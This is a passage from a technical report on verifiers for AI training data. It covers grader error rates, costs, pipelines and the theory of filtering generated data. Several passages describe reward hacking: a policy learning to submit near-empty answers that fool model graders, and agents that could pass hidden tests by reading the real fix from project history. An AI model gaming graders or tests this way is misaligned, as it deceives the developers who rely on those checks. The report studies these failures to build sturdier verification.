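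Harder items widen the gap between graders. Gupta and Joshi report that on a separate benchmark, also called VerifyBench, general models lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lost 8.

Audits of working pipelines often measure less than they appear to. *ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generated recordings of an agent using desktop software and kept those that a model grader judged successful. People then judged 100 of the kept recordings without seeing the grader's verdicts, and agreed with the grader on 87 (95% interval 79.0% to 92.2%). The paper calls this accuracy, but because the sample contains only accepted recordings, it measures precision and cannot show how many successful recordings the grader rejected.

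### Answers with no content

The graders rank differently on the bogus-answer test than on the accuracy test. General-verifier had the same precision as the discriminative xVerify-3B and higher recall, so a developer choosing between them on accuracy alone would pick General-verifier. It rejected about 98% of ordinary wrong answers but accepted 28.5% of one kind of bogus answer, while xVerify-3B accepted almost no bogus answers.

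Training a grader to verify can make it more likely to accept bogus answers. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a further-trained version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had better precision and recall than the original, but its acceptance rate for one kind of bogus answer rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* offers two reasons why discriminative graders resist bogus answers. A generative grader writes text before its verdict, and a bogus answer can influence that text. Training on verdicts alone may also teach a grader to ignore style. However, both discriminative graders in the test were xVerify models, so the cause could be something else about how those models were trained.

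Larger graders did better on average but still accepted bogus answers. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of them on average, and the mathematics version of the same size accepted 12.0%. Another study, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found much higher averages with a different set of nearly empty answers. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted an average of 80.6% of these, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, and OpenAI's o1 6.0%.

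Qwen2.5-72B appears in both studies, with false-positive rates of 1.2% and 66.8%, so a low rate on one set of bogus answers is weak evidence of a low rate on another. These models all date from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to fool. An ordinary generator rarely submits an empty answer, but a policy trained against the grader can learn to do so.

### When the grader cannot solve the task

A grader with a reference answer can compare the response to it instead of solving the problem. Without a reference, the grader makes more errors on harder problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a grader without references rejected 0.6% of correct responses on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. A developer who filtered training data with this grader would lose about half of the correct solutions to the hardest problems and almost none of those to the easiest.

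In the same study, the grader accepted a larger share of wrong responses as the generator improved. The share it caught fell from 68% to 17%, so its FPR rose from 32% to 83%. Stronger models may write more convincing prose, or their mistakes may be subtler.

The code graders in *Aletheia* help separate these explanations. Each grader had to pick the one program that passed every test from two to five candidates. Random guessing would be right about 32% of the time. In the easy comparisons, the wrong programs passed at most half of the tests. A second set of comparisons used stronger generators, but the wrong programs still passed at most half. In a third set, weak generators wrote the wrong programs, which passed 70% to 90% of the tests. The table gives the accuracy of graders with 14 billion parameters.

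| Grader's reasoning | Easy | Stronger generator | Near misses | Training cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, up to 4,096 tokens | 63.5% | 55.1% | 44.2% | $9.46 |
| Long style, up to 4,096 tokens | 73.2% | 65.0% | 54.6% | $8.56 |
| Long style, up to 16,384 tokens | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% | $36.99 |

The best grader's accuracy fell by 4 points when the generator was stronger and by 21 points when the wrong answers were near misses. This suggests that strong generators are hard to grade mainly because their wrong answers are closer to right. That would also explain why GPT-4's wrong programs passed short test suites more often than a weak model's did. Extra reasoning helped on all three sets but made training about four times as expensive. A grader with 1.5 billion parameters and short reasoning chose correctly on 31.2% of the near misses, no better than guessing.

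These scores overstate how well the graders would work as filters. Each grader only had to pick the best candidate, given that one program was correct. A filter has to decide whether a program is good enough to keep, and on a hard task all the candidates may be wrong.

### Rubric graders

A rubric breaks one hard judgement into many easier ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that compared a weak grader's verdicts on single criteria with those of a panel of frontier models. On medical rubrics, the weak grader had a false positive rate of 10.3% and a false negative rate of 6.8%. On science rubrics, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%, so the grader was more lenient there.

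At these rates, a science response that meets none of ten criteria still gets credit for about two, and one that meets all ten gets credit for about 9.6. The expected gap between the worst and best response shrinks from 10 points to 7.6. Responses that meet more criteria still score higher on average, but a grader that is more generous on some criteria than on others could rank two similar responses in the wrong order.

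Criteria that graders disagree on are harder to grade. RubricEval, a benchmark that the survey also covers, tested 18 graders on the harder half of such items. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that a grader marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet, ranged from 55.7% to 84.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. This range corresponds to J values from 0.11 to 0.70.

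None of these figures counts faults in the rubric. If a medical rubric omits a dangerous drug interaction, a grader can judge every criterion correctly and still give full marks to harmful advice. A better grader would not help, because somebody has to notice the omission and rewrite the rubric.

### Why a panel of graders adds little

Developers sometimes ask several graders and take the majority verdict. This works well if the graders' errors are independent. Nine independent graders, each right 80% of the time, would produce a correct majority 98% of the time. If all nine make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the developer has paid for eight extra verdicts that don't improve accuracy.

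Real graders are much closer to the second case. According to a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, nine frontier models carried about as much information as two independent votes. A standard formula shows how strong the correlation has to be for this to happen:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Nine graders count as two independent graders when the average correlation between two graders' errors, ρ, is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would count as only 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

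In that study, smarter ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. Another method in the survey, which tries to estimate what the graders' errors have in common, beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Adding a different kind of verifier, such as a test suite, may help more than adding another language model, because its errors are likely to have different causes.

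Correlated errors also affect audits that use models as the oracle. When a panel of frontier models grades a weaker model's verdicts, the audit counts a mistake that all the models share as a correct verdict. The medical and science error rates above may therefore be too low.

### Human judges

People agree closely when they have a reference answer and detailed instructions. In *VerifyBench*, agreement between annotators ranged from 0.88 to 0.92, where 1 is complete agreement. The annotators had rules for equivalent units, chemical names and biological terms, and they discussed difficult cases as they went. Part of the agreement comes from such conventions. For example, they marked a response as wrong if it derived the right result but stated a different final answer, and another team could reasonably have decided otherwise.

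GPT-4o matched the human annotators in *From Accuracy to Robustness* about as closely, so a good model grader seems to be a reasonable substitute for a person when comparing a short answer with a reference.

Step-by-step judgement is harder for people too. PRM800K is a widely used set of human verdicts on the steps of mathematical solutions, and Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of its labels are wrong. A perfect grader scored against these labels would appear to be only about 80% accurate. A process reward model trained on them may also learn some of the annotators' mistakes, particularly if those mistakes follow a pattern.

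Expert-written references can be worse. In a sample of Text2SQL tasks, which ask for a database query that answers a question written in ordinary language, 62% had annotation errors. Annotators have to understand the database and guess what ambiguous questions mean, and a mistake in either makes the reference query wrong.

### Where experts disagree

Judging a proposal for AI safety research is a task with no reference answer, no agreed rubric and no experiment that could settle the matter soon. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had a model write such proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

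Before the discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, barely above chance. After it, agreement was 68% among preferences they held with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

To build the benchmark, the team kept only confident preferences in which the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. The improvement came partly from discussion and partly from dropping pairs that researchers found hard to rank. Human experts can judge any pair of proposals, but on many pairs a different expert would reach the opposite verdict.

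The models that Baig and colleagues tested matched the labels on about 41% to 60% of the pairs, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. Almost all the scores were within two standard deviations of chance. Because there were so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The results are good evidence that models trail the researchers, but weak evidence about which model is best.

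The labels also limit how well any judge can score. If each pair has a true answer and two researchers err independently and equally often, 77% agreement means each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore match one researcher's labels on only about 87% of pairs. Under the same assumptions, a model that matches 60% of the labels is right about 64% of the time, still far below the researchers' 87%.

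The comparison may still understate what models can do. A commenter on *TASTE* points out that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search, and estimates that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Unlike the model, the researchers could talk to a colleague before settling on a score. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to put too much weight on how directly each one addressed it.

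Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on the proposals, although both were among the best models on general benchmarks of agentic work, in which a model carries out multi-step tasks on its own.

Judging whether an idea is new causes similar trouble. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to the evaluation setup produced very different verdicts from models. A pipeline that filtered research ideas this way could keep or discard the same idea depending on the setup.

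## What published training pipelines show about cost and coverage

An audit tests one verifier at a time, but a developer needs a verifier for every kind of task in the training data. Developers' reports show that they usually pick the cheapest check a task allows. They also put a lot of work into creating tasks that can be checked cheaply, which often costs far more than the checking itself.

Two early models set the pattern of using rules and programs to check answers where possible. Ai2 coined the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for its work on Tülu 3 (2024), which used rules to check answers to mathematics problems and small programs to check whether responses followed instructions about their form. For DeepSeek-R1 (2025), DeepSeek checked mathematics answers with rules and competition programs with test cases. It avoided learned reward models for reasoning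 tasks because the policy might exploit them and retraining them would take more compute. It did use them for general requests such as writing, which no rule could judge.

### Which verifier goes with which task

NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a more recent pipeline, in which the company fine-tuned a large open model on generated data before reinforcement learning. It chose the checks for that data by domain.

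| Generated data | Check before training |
|---|---|
| Programs for graphics processors | Compile the program, test its numerical results, and keep the fastest correct one |
| Competition programs | Sample solutions from a teacher model and reject bad ones |
| Chip designs | Check the syntax, then use human-written rubrics to check that description and design match |
| Records of agents fixing software | Flag malformed tool calls, leftover debugging code, and edits without a test run |
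| Science answers | Have a model grader judge format and quality of reasoning |
| Chat | Have a reward model pick the best of several replies |

The checks lower in the table give less evidence about whether an output is correct. The flags on agent records describe how the agent worked, and an agent can run the tests, leave no debugging code and still misunderstand the bug. Picking the best of several chat replies always keeps one, even if all of them are bad.

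Such a list shows what the developer adopted. Testing whether a cheaper check would have worked as well would require training a second model on data checked that way, and developers seldom do this at full scale. They also choose what to disclose, so they may not report a grader that failed and never reached the final pipeline.

NVIDIA combined many kinds of task in one stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and sampled 16 answers per prompt. It also trained a specialist model for software engineering, which earned its reward by passing hidden tests. An agent could pass these tests by looking up the real fix in the project's later history instead of solving the task. NVIDIA therefore deleted that history from each task's container and blocked commands that would download it. This work adds to the fixed cost of a test suite, on top of the cost of writing the tests.

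This was one of more than ten specialists that NVIDIA then used in place of a verifier. The main model wrote an answer, and training moved its probability for each token towards the relevant specialist's. This gave a training signal at every token, one answer per prompt was enough, and no tests had to run on the main model's answers. But if a specialist learned a bad habit from a faulty test suite, the main model can learn it too.

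### Making tasks fit the verifier

A developer can raise task coverage by choosing tasks that a cheap verifier can handle. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) uses six of the seven parts of a training set that NVIDIA released with a smaller model. The six parts contain multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics from two sources, instruction-following tasks, tasks that require JSON files in a given format, and programming tasks with up to 50 tests each. Rules can score all of them without a model grader. This complete coverage is weak evidence that rules could score ordinary work, which rarely takes the form of multiple-choice questions.

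Developers can sometimes redesign a task so that a rule can replace a hard judgement. To train resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents, NVIDIA designed each hidden instruction to require a tool that the user's task did not need. A program can then detect obedience by looking for a call to that tool, but it would miss hidden text that only made the agent's summary misleading. *Golden Goose* (2026) goes further and converts ordinary internet text that contains reasoning into checkable tasks, without experts or hand-made environments.

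Proof checkers need the most conversion, because almost no existing work comes with a formal statement. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes generating data for Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs written in Rust. The researchers could find only eight open-source systems verified with Verus. An earlier dataset had started from 21,000 existing programs and ended with about 10,000 verified ones. The researchers removed the limit set by existing programs by having a model write each program, its formal specification and its proof together.

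On its own, the model produced more and more duplicates, so the researchers stopped it when they made up 95% of the latest 500 programs. Verus experts also wrote nearly 1,000 seed programs, each showing one feature of the tool, and the model wrote 2,000 variations on each. The experts then added seeds for features that were still rare. After removing duplicates and running Verus on the rest, the researchers had 6.9 million verified programs. If the experts wrote 1,500 seeds in all at $100 each, the seeds would add about two cents per verified program.

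As with Lean, the guarantee covers only the formal specification, and here the model wrote the specification too. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output has the same length as the input, a program that sorts nothing could pass. The number of verified programs is therefore weak evidence of how useful they are for training. Better evidence is that the trained model proved about three times as many held-out programs as models trained on earlier generated datasets.

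Some faults can't be found by checking examples one at a time. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a collection of agent records in which the repository was always in a folder called /workspace. The model learned to look there, and its pass rate fell by 40% when an evaluation put the repository elsewhere without the model being told where. Each record could be correct on its own, because the fault was that they all used the same folder.

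### A staged pipeline, step by step

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SKT*, describe a pipeline that combines several verifiers and puts the cheap ones first. It produces training data for *agent skills*, which are packages of instructions and files that an agent can load when a task calls for them. A model reads one to three skills and writes a task that requires them. The task includes instructions, a workspace, a program that scores the result, and a reference solution. It then goes through these steps:

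1. *Rules.* A program confirms that all the parts exist, that the file paths work, and that the model opened every skill before writing the task. It runs the reference solution in a clean workspace, where the result must get full marks. It also looks for answers copied word for word into text that the solver will see.
2. *Agent review.* A model checks what rules cannot establish. The instructions must make clear what to produce and where to put it, the workspace must contain all the necessary information, and the visible text must not give away the answer in other words. An agent then attempts the task with the skills and without them, and must score higher with them.
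3. *Difficulty.* A smaller model attempts the task five times. If it gets full marks three times or more, the task is too easy.
4. *Repair.* When a task fails a step, a model receives the reason and revises the task, which then restarts at step 1. The restart is necessary because a change that makes a task harder might also break its reference solution. The pipeline discards tasks that still fail after a fixed number of repairs.

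Four teacher models then attempted each of the 4,000 accepted tasks through two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools, for a total of 32,000 combinations of task, teacher and harness. A rule-based check required full marks and a complete record, and a model grader checked that each skill had influenced the work. The pipeline kept a successful record for 27,164 combinations, or 85%.

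When an attempt failed, the teacher started again without learning why. This differs from the treatment of faulty tasks, probably because feedback on a failed attempt could reveal how the hidden scoring program works. The record would then show an agent using information it would not normally have.

Most of the checking cost comes from running agents. Each accepted task needed at least seven attempts, two to compare results with and without skills and five to check difficulty, and repaired tasks needed more. For 4,000 tasks, that is at least 28,000 attempts, slightly more than the number of records the pipeline kept.

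The comparison with and without skills is also noisy because it uses only one attempt of each kind. Suppose the skills are useless and the agent gets full marks half the time and zero otherwise. It will still score higher with the skills 25% of the time by luck, and each repair of the task creates another chance for this to happen. More attempts would reduce this error but add to the largest expense.

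To test the whole pipeline, Tan and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on comparable data that had not been verified or repaired. Its average score fell on all four benchmarks, while training on the verified data raised all four, leaving gaps of 12 to 25 points between the two models. This is strong evidence that checking helps, but it doesn't show which step was worth its cost. One benchmark came from the same pipeline, so its tasks resemble the training data more closely than ordinary work does. A single model also wrote, repaired and reviewed the tasks, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

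### Where a model judge missed what a rule catches

*ToolLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that generates data for teaching models to call software functions and checks each part of an example as soon as a model has written it. The pipeline first selects the functions, then has a model write a user request that needs them, and finally has it fill in the arguments. At each stage, a model judge looks for errors of meaning, while rules and a parser check the format. If a check fails, the model gets specific feedback on the error and up to three more tries.

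People reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 94. Some of the disagreements involved type errors, such as a fractional number where the function required an integer. A schema check, which compares each argument with its declared type, always catches these errors and takes almost no compute. The judge also accepted a place name that wasn't a city for an argument that required a city. A schema check would miss this error because city names and other place names are both text.

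After three retries, 280 examples still failed at least one check and were discarded. The judge alone rejected 192 of them, the rules alone rejected 83, and both rejected five. The two checks found different problems, which is a reason to use both. Nobody established how many of the rejections were correct, so the counts don't measure either check's accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues also compared repairing rejected examples with throwing them away. The table shows a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a function-calling benchmark.

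| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 82.1% |
| Generated examples, unchecked | 80.0% |
| Same checks, rejected examples discarded | 82.6% |
| Same checks, rejected examples repaired | 86.4% |

Discarding bad examples removed the harm they caused but brought little further improvement. Repairing them worked much better, though it also used more compute and probably left more examples to train on. The researchers estimate that producing the 11,024 examples took 33.4 million tokens, or about 3,000 each. This is low partly because the pipeline never ran the functions, so it could not detect well-formed calls that would fail in use.

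*SCALECUA* (2026) generates tasks for agents that operate a computer and requires each task to pass a rule check, a model judge and a trial run. With the full pipeline, 94.5% of the generated scoring programs ran, though a program that runs can still give the wrong score. Removing the judge reduced this rate by 32.2%, compared with 8.3% for removing the rules. The judge was therefore worth including even when measured only by whether the programs ran.

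### What developers pay

For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain collected information from 18 people who build or use reinforcement learning environments. An *environment* is the simulated setting where an agent works, such as a copy of a website. One environment may support hundreds of tasks. The table compares the prices Barber and Denain report, from around the start of 2026, with a price from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis and the costs of three pipelines that generate tasks automatically: SCALECUA, *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) and *AgentSynth* (2025).

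| Item | Price | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, usually human-made | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Early 2026 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Early 2026 | SemiAnalysis |
| High-quality copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Early 2026 | Barber and Denain |
| Generated computer task with its scoring program | $0.93 to $1.01 | July 2026 | *SCALECUA* |
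| Generated app environment with its scoring program | $0.27 | February 2026 | *GUI-GENESIS* |
| Generated computer task | $0.10 | June 2025 | *AgentSynth* |

These are all fixed costs, and they cover the task and its setting as well as the verifier. Sellers charge four or five times as much for exclusive use. A $20,000 website copy that supports 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each task.

Much of the cost of human work goes to finding faults in the verifier. The people Barber and Denain interviewed named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and one founder said achieving it takes many rounds of revision. Hard tasks also cost more, because a task that a model never solves may be impossible, and the seller may have to pay a second person to check by solving it without seeing the answer.

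AgentSynth estimates the labour that went into several human-made benchmarks. OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, took about 4.4 hours per task, and another benchmark took 17.1. The paper assumes wages of $2 to $25 an hour, with the top figure being its estimate for graduate students. At those wages, a task costs $9 to $110 for OSWorld and up to about $425 for the other benchmark. Specialists such as doctors would cost more. At $25 an hour, a three-minute human inspection of one attempt costs $1.25, about 25 times as much as the model-written comparison scripts in Rajan's audit of software patches.

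The generated tasks look thousands of times cheaper than the human-made ones, but the comparison is uneven because their prices cover model use and leave out the researchers' time. In GUI-GENESIS, 17% of the 1,118 environments failed the pipeline's own verification, but the developers kept them in the training set to match a comparison with real apps. Counting only environments that passed raises the price per environment from 27 to 33 cents, which is still very low. A larger unknown is how many of the scoring programs that passed give wrong verdicts.

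Akshansh, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Trading Human Curation for Synthetic Augmentation in RLVR*, come closer to a fair comparison because they trained models on different mixtures of human-written and generated tasks. They generated variations of a small set of human-written tasks and kept those that passed preset checks. Using these variations in place of additional human-written tasks preserved average performance on ten benchmarks. After adjusting for cost, they put the advantage of generated tasks at 1.4 to 11.6 times, depending on how much a human-written task costs relative to a generated one. The method still needs human-written tasks as a starting point.

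A cheap task can also waste the compute spent on training with it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that compute at $2,400 per task. The company, which sells such tasks, assumes five training runs at $480 each, with 64 attempts per run, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens. The estimate falls to $600 with the 16 attempts per prompt that NVIDIA used, and would be lower still for a developer that pays less per token. Even then, the risk of wasting $600 of compute is a good reason not to accept a faulty test suite to save $50.

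Reinforcement learning spreads a task's fixed cost over many verdicts, but a $1,000 task that receives 64 attempts in each of five runs still costs $3.13 per verdict, before counting the cost of running tests. The fixed cost therefore remains the larger part of the cost per verdict for an expensive human-made task. For a generated task costing $1, the fixed cost is about a third of a cent per verdict, and the cost of running the verifier starts to matter.

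Developers can reduce that running cost by training a smaller grader. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate the rubric verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter one. The smaller model also judges all the criteria in one pass instead of rereading the response for each one. This approach adds some fixed cost, and the smaller model may copy the larger one's mistakes.

A slow verifier can also leave expensive hardware idle. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* prices training time at $100 per hour for o4-mini, a model from April 2025. If waiting for the verifier counts as training time, ten extra seconds in each of 1,000 training steps would add $278.

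### An ordering, and where it breaks

Wan and colleagues survey robot verifiers and compare them by *availability* and *credibility*. A verifier is more available when its verdicts take fewer resources, come earlier and can come more often. It is more credible when a high score is stronger evidence of success at the task. The survey divides verifiers into human judges, rules and formal checks, learned models, and signals from inside the policy, such as its uncertainty. Wan and colleagues use the phrase "no free checker" for their finding that credibility tends to fall as availability rises.

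Answer rules seem to be an exception. They run in less than a millisecond and almost never accept a wrong answer in mathematics. But they work only on short answers with a known reference, so they cover fewer tasks. The table orders the verifiers by the usual cost of each additional verdict and includes their coverage. The last column draws on the audits of each type.

| Verifier | One more verdict | Fixed cost | Task coverage | Usual error |
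|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rule | Under a millisecond | Reference answer | Short answers in a standard form | Rejects correct answers |
| Unit tests | Usually seconds or less | Tests and a place to run them, up to thousands of dollars for a complex task | Programs and tasks with a checkable result | Accept wrong programs |
| Proof checker | Usually low | Formal statement | Claims that someone has formalised | Depends on whether the statement is too weak or too strong |
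| Model grader with a reference | One model call | Reference answer, sometimes training | Most questions with a known answer | Often accepts wrong answers, but some graders mostly reject correct ones |
| Rubric grader | One or more longer model calls | Rubric, sometimes training | Most open-ended work | Gives credit for unmet criteria |
| Human expert | Minutes or hours of pay | Instructions and training | Nearly everything | Disagrees with other experts |

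A slow test suite can cost more to run than a code grader. If a programming task has 50 tests and a slow program takes two seconds on each, one verdict costs about 0.14 cents at $0.05 per hour for a processor core. A code grader that takes 300 milliseconds, the time reported in *Aletheia*, costs about 0.017 cents even if it has a $2-an-hour graphics processor to itself. The tests cost about eight times as much as the grader in this case, but if the suite finishes in one second, the grader costs about twelve times as much as the tests.

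How proof checkers compare with other verifiers on cost depends on where the formal statement comes from. If a model invents the whole problem, as in the Verus data, the statement costs little more than the tokens used to generate it. But if the statement has to capture what a particular user wants, an expert may have to write or check it, which can cost more than having the same expert judge the program directly.

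Human experts are also the cheapest option for small jobs. If an expert charges $25 to judge an output and a $1,000 test environment could judge it at almost no marginal cost, the environment pays off only after 40 judgments. A policy in training can produce that many answers to one prompt in a few steps, but a developer who wants to check two solutions per task before fine-tuning would spend less on the expert.

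## Theory: how accurate a filter on training data must be

Published pipelines rarely show how accurate a verifier needed to be. Several theorists have calculated the required accuracy using models simple enough to analyse exactly. Their answers differ mainly because they assume different kinds of verifier error.

### Model collapse

Model collapse can occur when each new model trains on an earlier one's output, because errors build up. A model trained on a finite sample has some error, which carries over into the data it generates. The next model inherits that error and adds sampling error of its own. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Model Collapse* that extra generated data then improves a model less than extra human-written data would.

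Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, work this out for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. Estimating d weights from n real examples leaves a squared prediction error of about d/n. Suppose a developer generates m new examples from this model, adds random noise of size σ to each answer, and refits the model on all of them. The error becomes roughly

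d/n + dσ²/m

The first term is the error carried over from the first model, and the second is new error. Increasing m shrinks the second term, but no amount of generated data reduces the first, because the generated examples contain no information about the truth that the first model lacked. A verifier can supply that information.

### The breakdown point

Feng and colleagues study questions with two possible answers. A generator answers each question and is wrong with probability p. A filter keeps a correct example with probability φ, which is its recall, and a wrong one with probability ψ, which is its false positive rate (FPR). A new model then trains only on the examples that survive. With unlimited data, the new model is perfectly accurate if p is below the *breakdown point*

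p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and perfectly inaccurate if p is above it.

The formula follows from counting the examples that pass the filter. Of all generated examples, a share (1 − p)φ is correct and passes, and a share pψ is wrong and passes. These shares are equal when p/(1 − p) = φ/ψ, and solving for p gives p*. The filter's precision is therefore exactly 50% at the breakdown point.

Suppose φ is 0.9 and ψ is 0.3. Then p* is 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75. If the generator is wrong 75% of the time, the filter keeps equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, each 22.5% of all the answers generated. At an error rate of 70%, it keeps more correct answers (27%) than wrong ones (21%). At 80%, it keeps more wrong answers (24%) than correct ones (18%), and the new model learns the wrong answers.

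The table applies the formula to error rates from the audits of real verifiers.

| Filter | Recall (φ) | FPR (ψ) | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| HumanEval's original tests, on GPT-4's programs | 100% | 51% | 0.66 |
| Model grader on MATH-500 | 83.8% | 33.6% | 0.71 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 60.8% | 2.0% | 0.97 |
| Answer rule on MATH-500 | 89.6% | 0% | 1.00 |

The breakdown point depends only on the ratio of ψ to φ. AceMath-7B-RM rejects far more correct answers than the MATH-500 grader, yet it works with a much worse generator because it accepts so few wrong ones. When generating data is cheap, a developer can replace wrongly rejected examples by sampling again, but wrongly accepted examples stay in the training set. Any filter with a positive Youden's J has a breakdown point above 0.5, but a generator that is wrong 90% of the time needs a filter with a breakdown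 point above 0.9.

### Why the jump is an idealisation

The switch from 0% to 100% accuracy requires unlimited data. Even a small majority of correct survivors then outweighs all sampling noise. In the example with a 70% error rate, 56% of survivors are correct. A majority vote among survivors on a single question would be right 66% of the time with 11 survivors, about 90% of the time with 101, and almost always with 1,001. With finite data, accuracy therefore changes gradually around the breakdown point. The theorem also measures accuracy against the best possible classifier, so "100%" means matching that classifier, which may make mistakes.

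In simulations with limited data, Feng and colleagues found that training on more filtered data can make a model worse. One of their filters used a decision boundary tilted 15 degrees from the true one. Models trained on around 10,000 of the examples it selected did better than models trained on more. The model probably learns the boundary's rough direction from a small sample and starts to learn the filter's tilt as the sample grows.

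The theorem allows only two answers, which makes it stricter than it would be for many real tasks. If wrong answers were spread evenly over four alternatives, the correct answer would still be the most common survivor of the same filter (0.9 and 0.3) at a generator error of 90%. If the wrong survivors all gave the same answer, the limit would again be 75%.

The filter must also select examples independently, meaning that whether it keeps one example does not depend on the others. A filter that keeps the best of several replies breaks this assumption.

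How the theorem treats the generator's mistakes is more doubtful. Without a filter, the breakdown point is 0.5, so a generator that is right 51% of the time should produce a perfect successor. Yet in the regression example, unfiltered data never removes the inherited error. The theorem treats mistakes as noise that averages out over a large sample, but a real generator often repeats the same mistake on the same kind of question. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* raises a similar objection, that modeling errors as noisy labels ignores the link between a question and its generated answer.

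Developers can partly allow for this by calculating the breakdown point for each kind of task. A verifier with 90% recall and a 5% FPR has a breakdown point of 0.95. Suppose half the outputs come from easy tasks, where the generator is wrong 80% of the time, and half from hard ones, where it is wrong 98% of the time. The average error rate of 89% is below the breakdown point, but the rate on hard tasks is above it, so most of the hard-task examples the filter keeps are wrong.

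The audits found that error rates also change with the generator. Feng and colleagues show that when the filter is a classifier that keeps the examples it agrees with, φ and ψ depend on how closely its mistakes match the generator's.

For outputs with graded quality, such as summaries, the paper replaces "correct" with a score s between 0 and 1. The generator's error p becomes 1 minus the average score. φ is the total score of the kept outputs divided by the total score of all outputs, and ψ is the same ratio for 1 − s. Suppose half the outputs score 0.8, half score 0.4, and the filter keeps only the better half. Then φ is 0.67, ψ is 0.25 and p* is 0.73, well above the generator's error of 0.4. The theorem covers only the two-answer case, so for graded outputs p* is a rough guide with no guarantee.

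### A verifier with a bias

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* also studies linear regression, but with a verifier that has a consistent bias instead of random errors. The verifier has, in effect, its own estimate of the true weights, which the paper calls its knowledge centre. It accepts a generated answer if it is close enough to the one this estimate would give. The verifier's *bias* is the distance between its estimate and the true weights, and its *selectivity* is how close an answer must be to be accepted.

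Filtering discards outlying answers, which reduces the variance of the next model, but it also pulls that model towards the verifier's estimate. For each direction in the data, the squared error after one round is approximately

b² + v²E + v/N

Here E is the original model's squared error, b measures the pull from the verifier's bias, v (below 1) measures how much the filter reduces variance, and N is the number of accepted examples. The formula omits a term that is zero when the verifier is unbiased. With an unbiased verifier, many accepted examples and v = 0.6, one round cuts the squared error to 36% of its original value.

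With a biased verifier, a round helps only if b² is less than (1 − v²)E. The tolerable bias therefore shrinks as the original model improves, so a verifier that improves a weak model can damage a strong one. If the developer had started with 100 times as much real data, E would be 100 times smaller and the verifier could have only a tenth as much bias.

Repeating the process makes the verifier's bias matter more. Apart from sampling noise, each round multiplies the distance between the model and the verifier's estimate by a constant factor below one. If that factor is 0.8, about 1% of the original squared distance remains after ten rounds. As long as the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, wherever it started. A stricter verifier speeds up this convergence but does not change the estimate the model converges to.

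The final squared error therefore equals the square of the verifier's bias. With no bias, the model converges to the truth, although this takes many rounds even with a perfect verifier. With a small bias, the model improves at first and then levels off or gets worse. With a large bias, it ends up worse than it began. Retraining for many rounds improves the model only if the verifier's estimate is closer to the truth than the original model was. In a simulation of 60 rounds with a biased verifier, the model settled on the verifier's estimate.

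In these results, the error changes smoothly with the bias, without a sudden jump. The results assume that one true set of weights exists and that the model can represent it. An essay or a conversation may have no single truth from which to measure a bias.

### A verifier with a tolerance

Sheen and Zhou assume a verifier with no bias, which accepts any answer within a distance δ of the truth. Whether filtering with it improves the model depends on how δ compares with the noise σ that the developer adds during generation and with the typical size of the original model's error, e = √(d/n). For a language model, the noise corresponds to the randomness of sampling, which developers adjust with a temperature setting.

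Some noise in the model's answers is useful because it can cancel the model's error. Suppose the true answer is 10, the model's usual answer is 9.9, and the verifier accepts anything from 9.95 to 10.05. If the noise is around 0.2, some answers land in that range, and training on them moves the model towards 10. If the noise is only 0.01, almost none do. The verifier then mostly accepts answers to questions the model already answered accurately, so the model learns little.

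The table gives the part of the error that remains from the original model when training updates all its weights. The formulas leave out constant factors.

| Relative sizes | Remaining original error | Effect of filtering |
|---|---|---|
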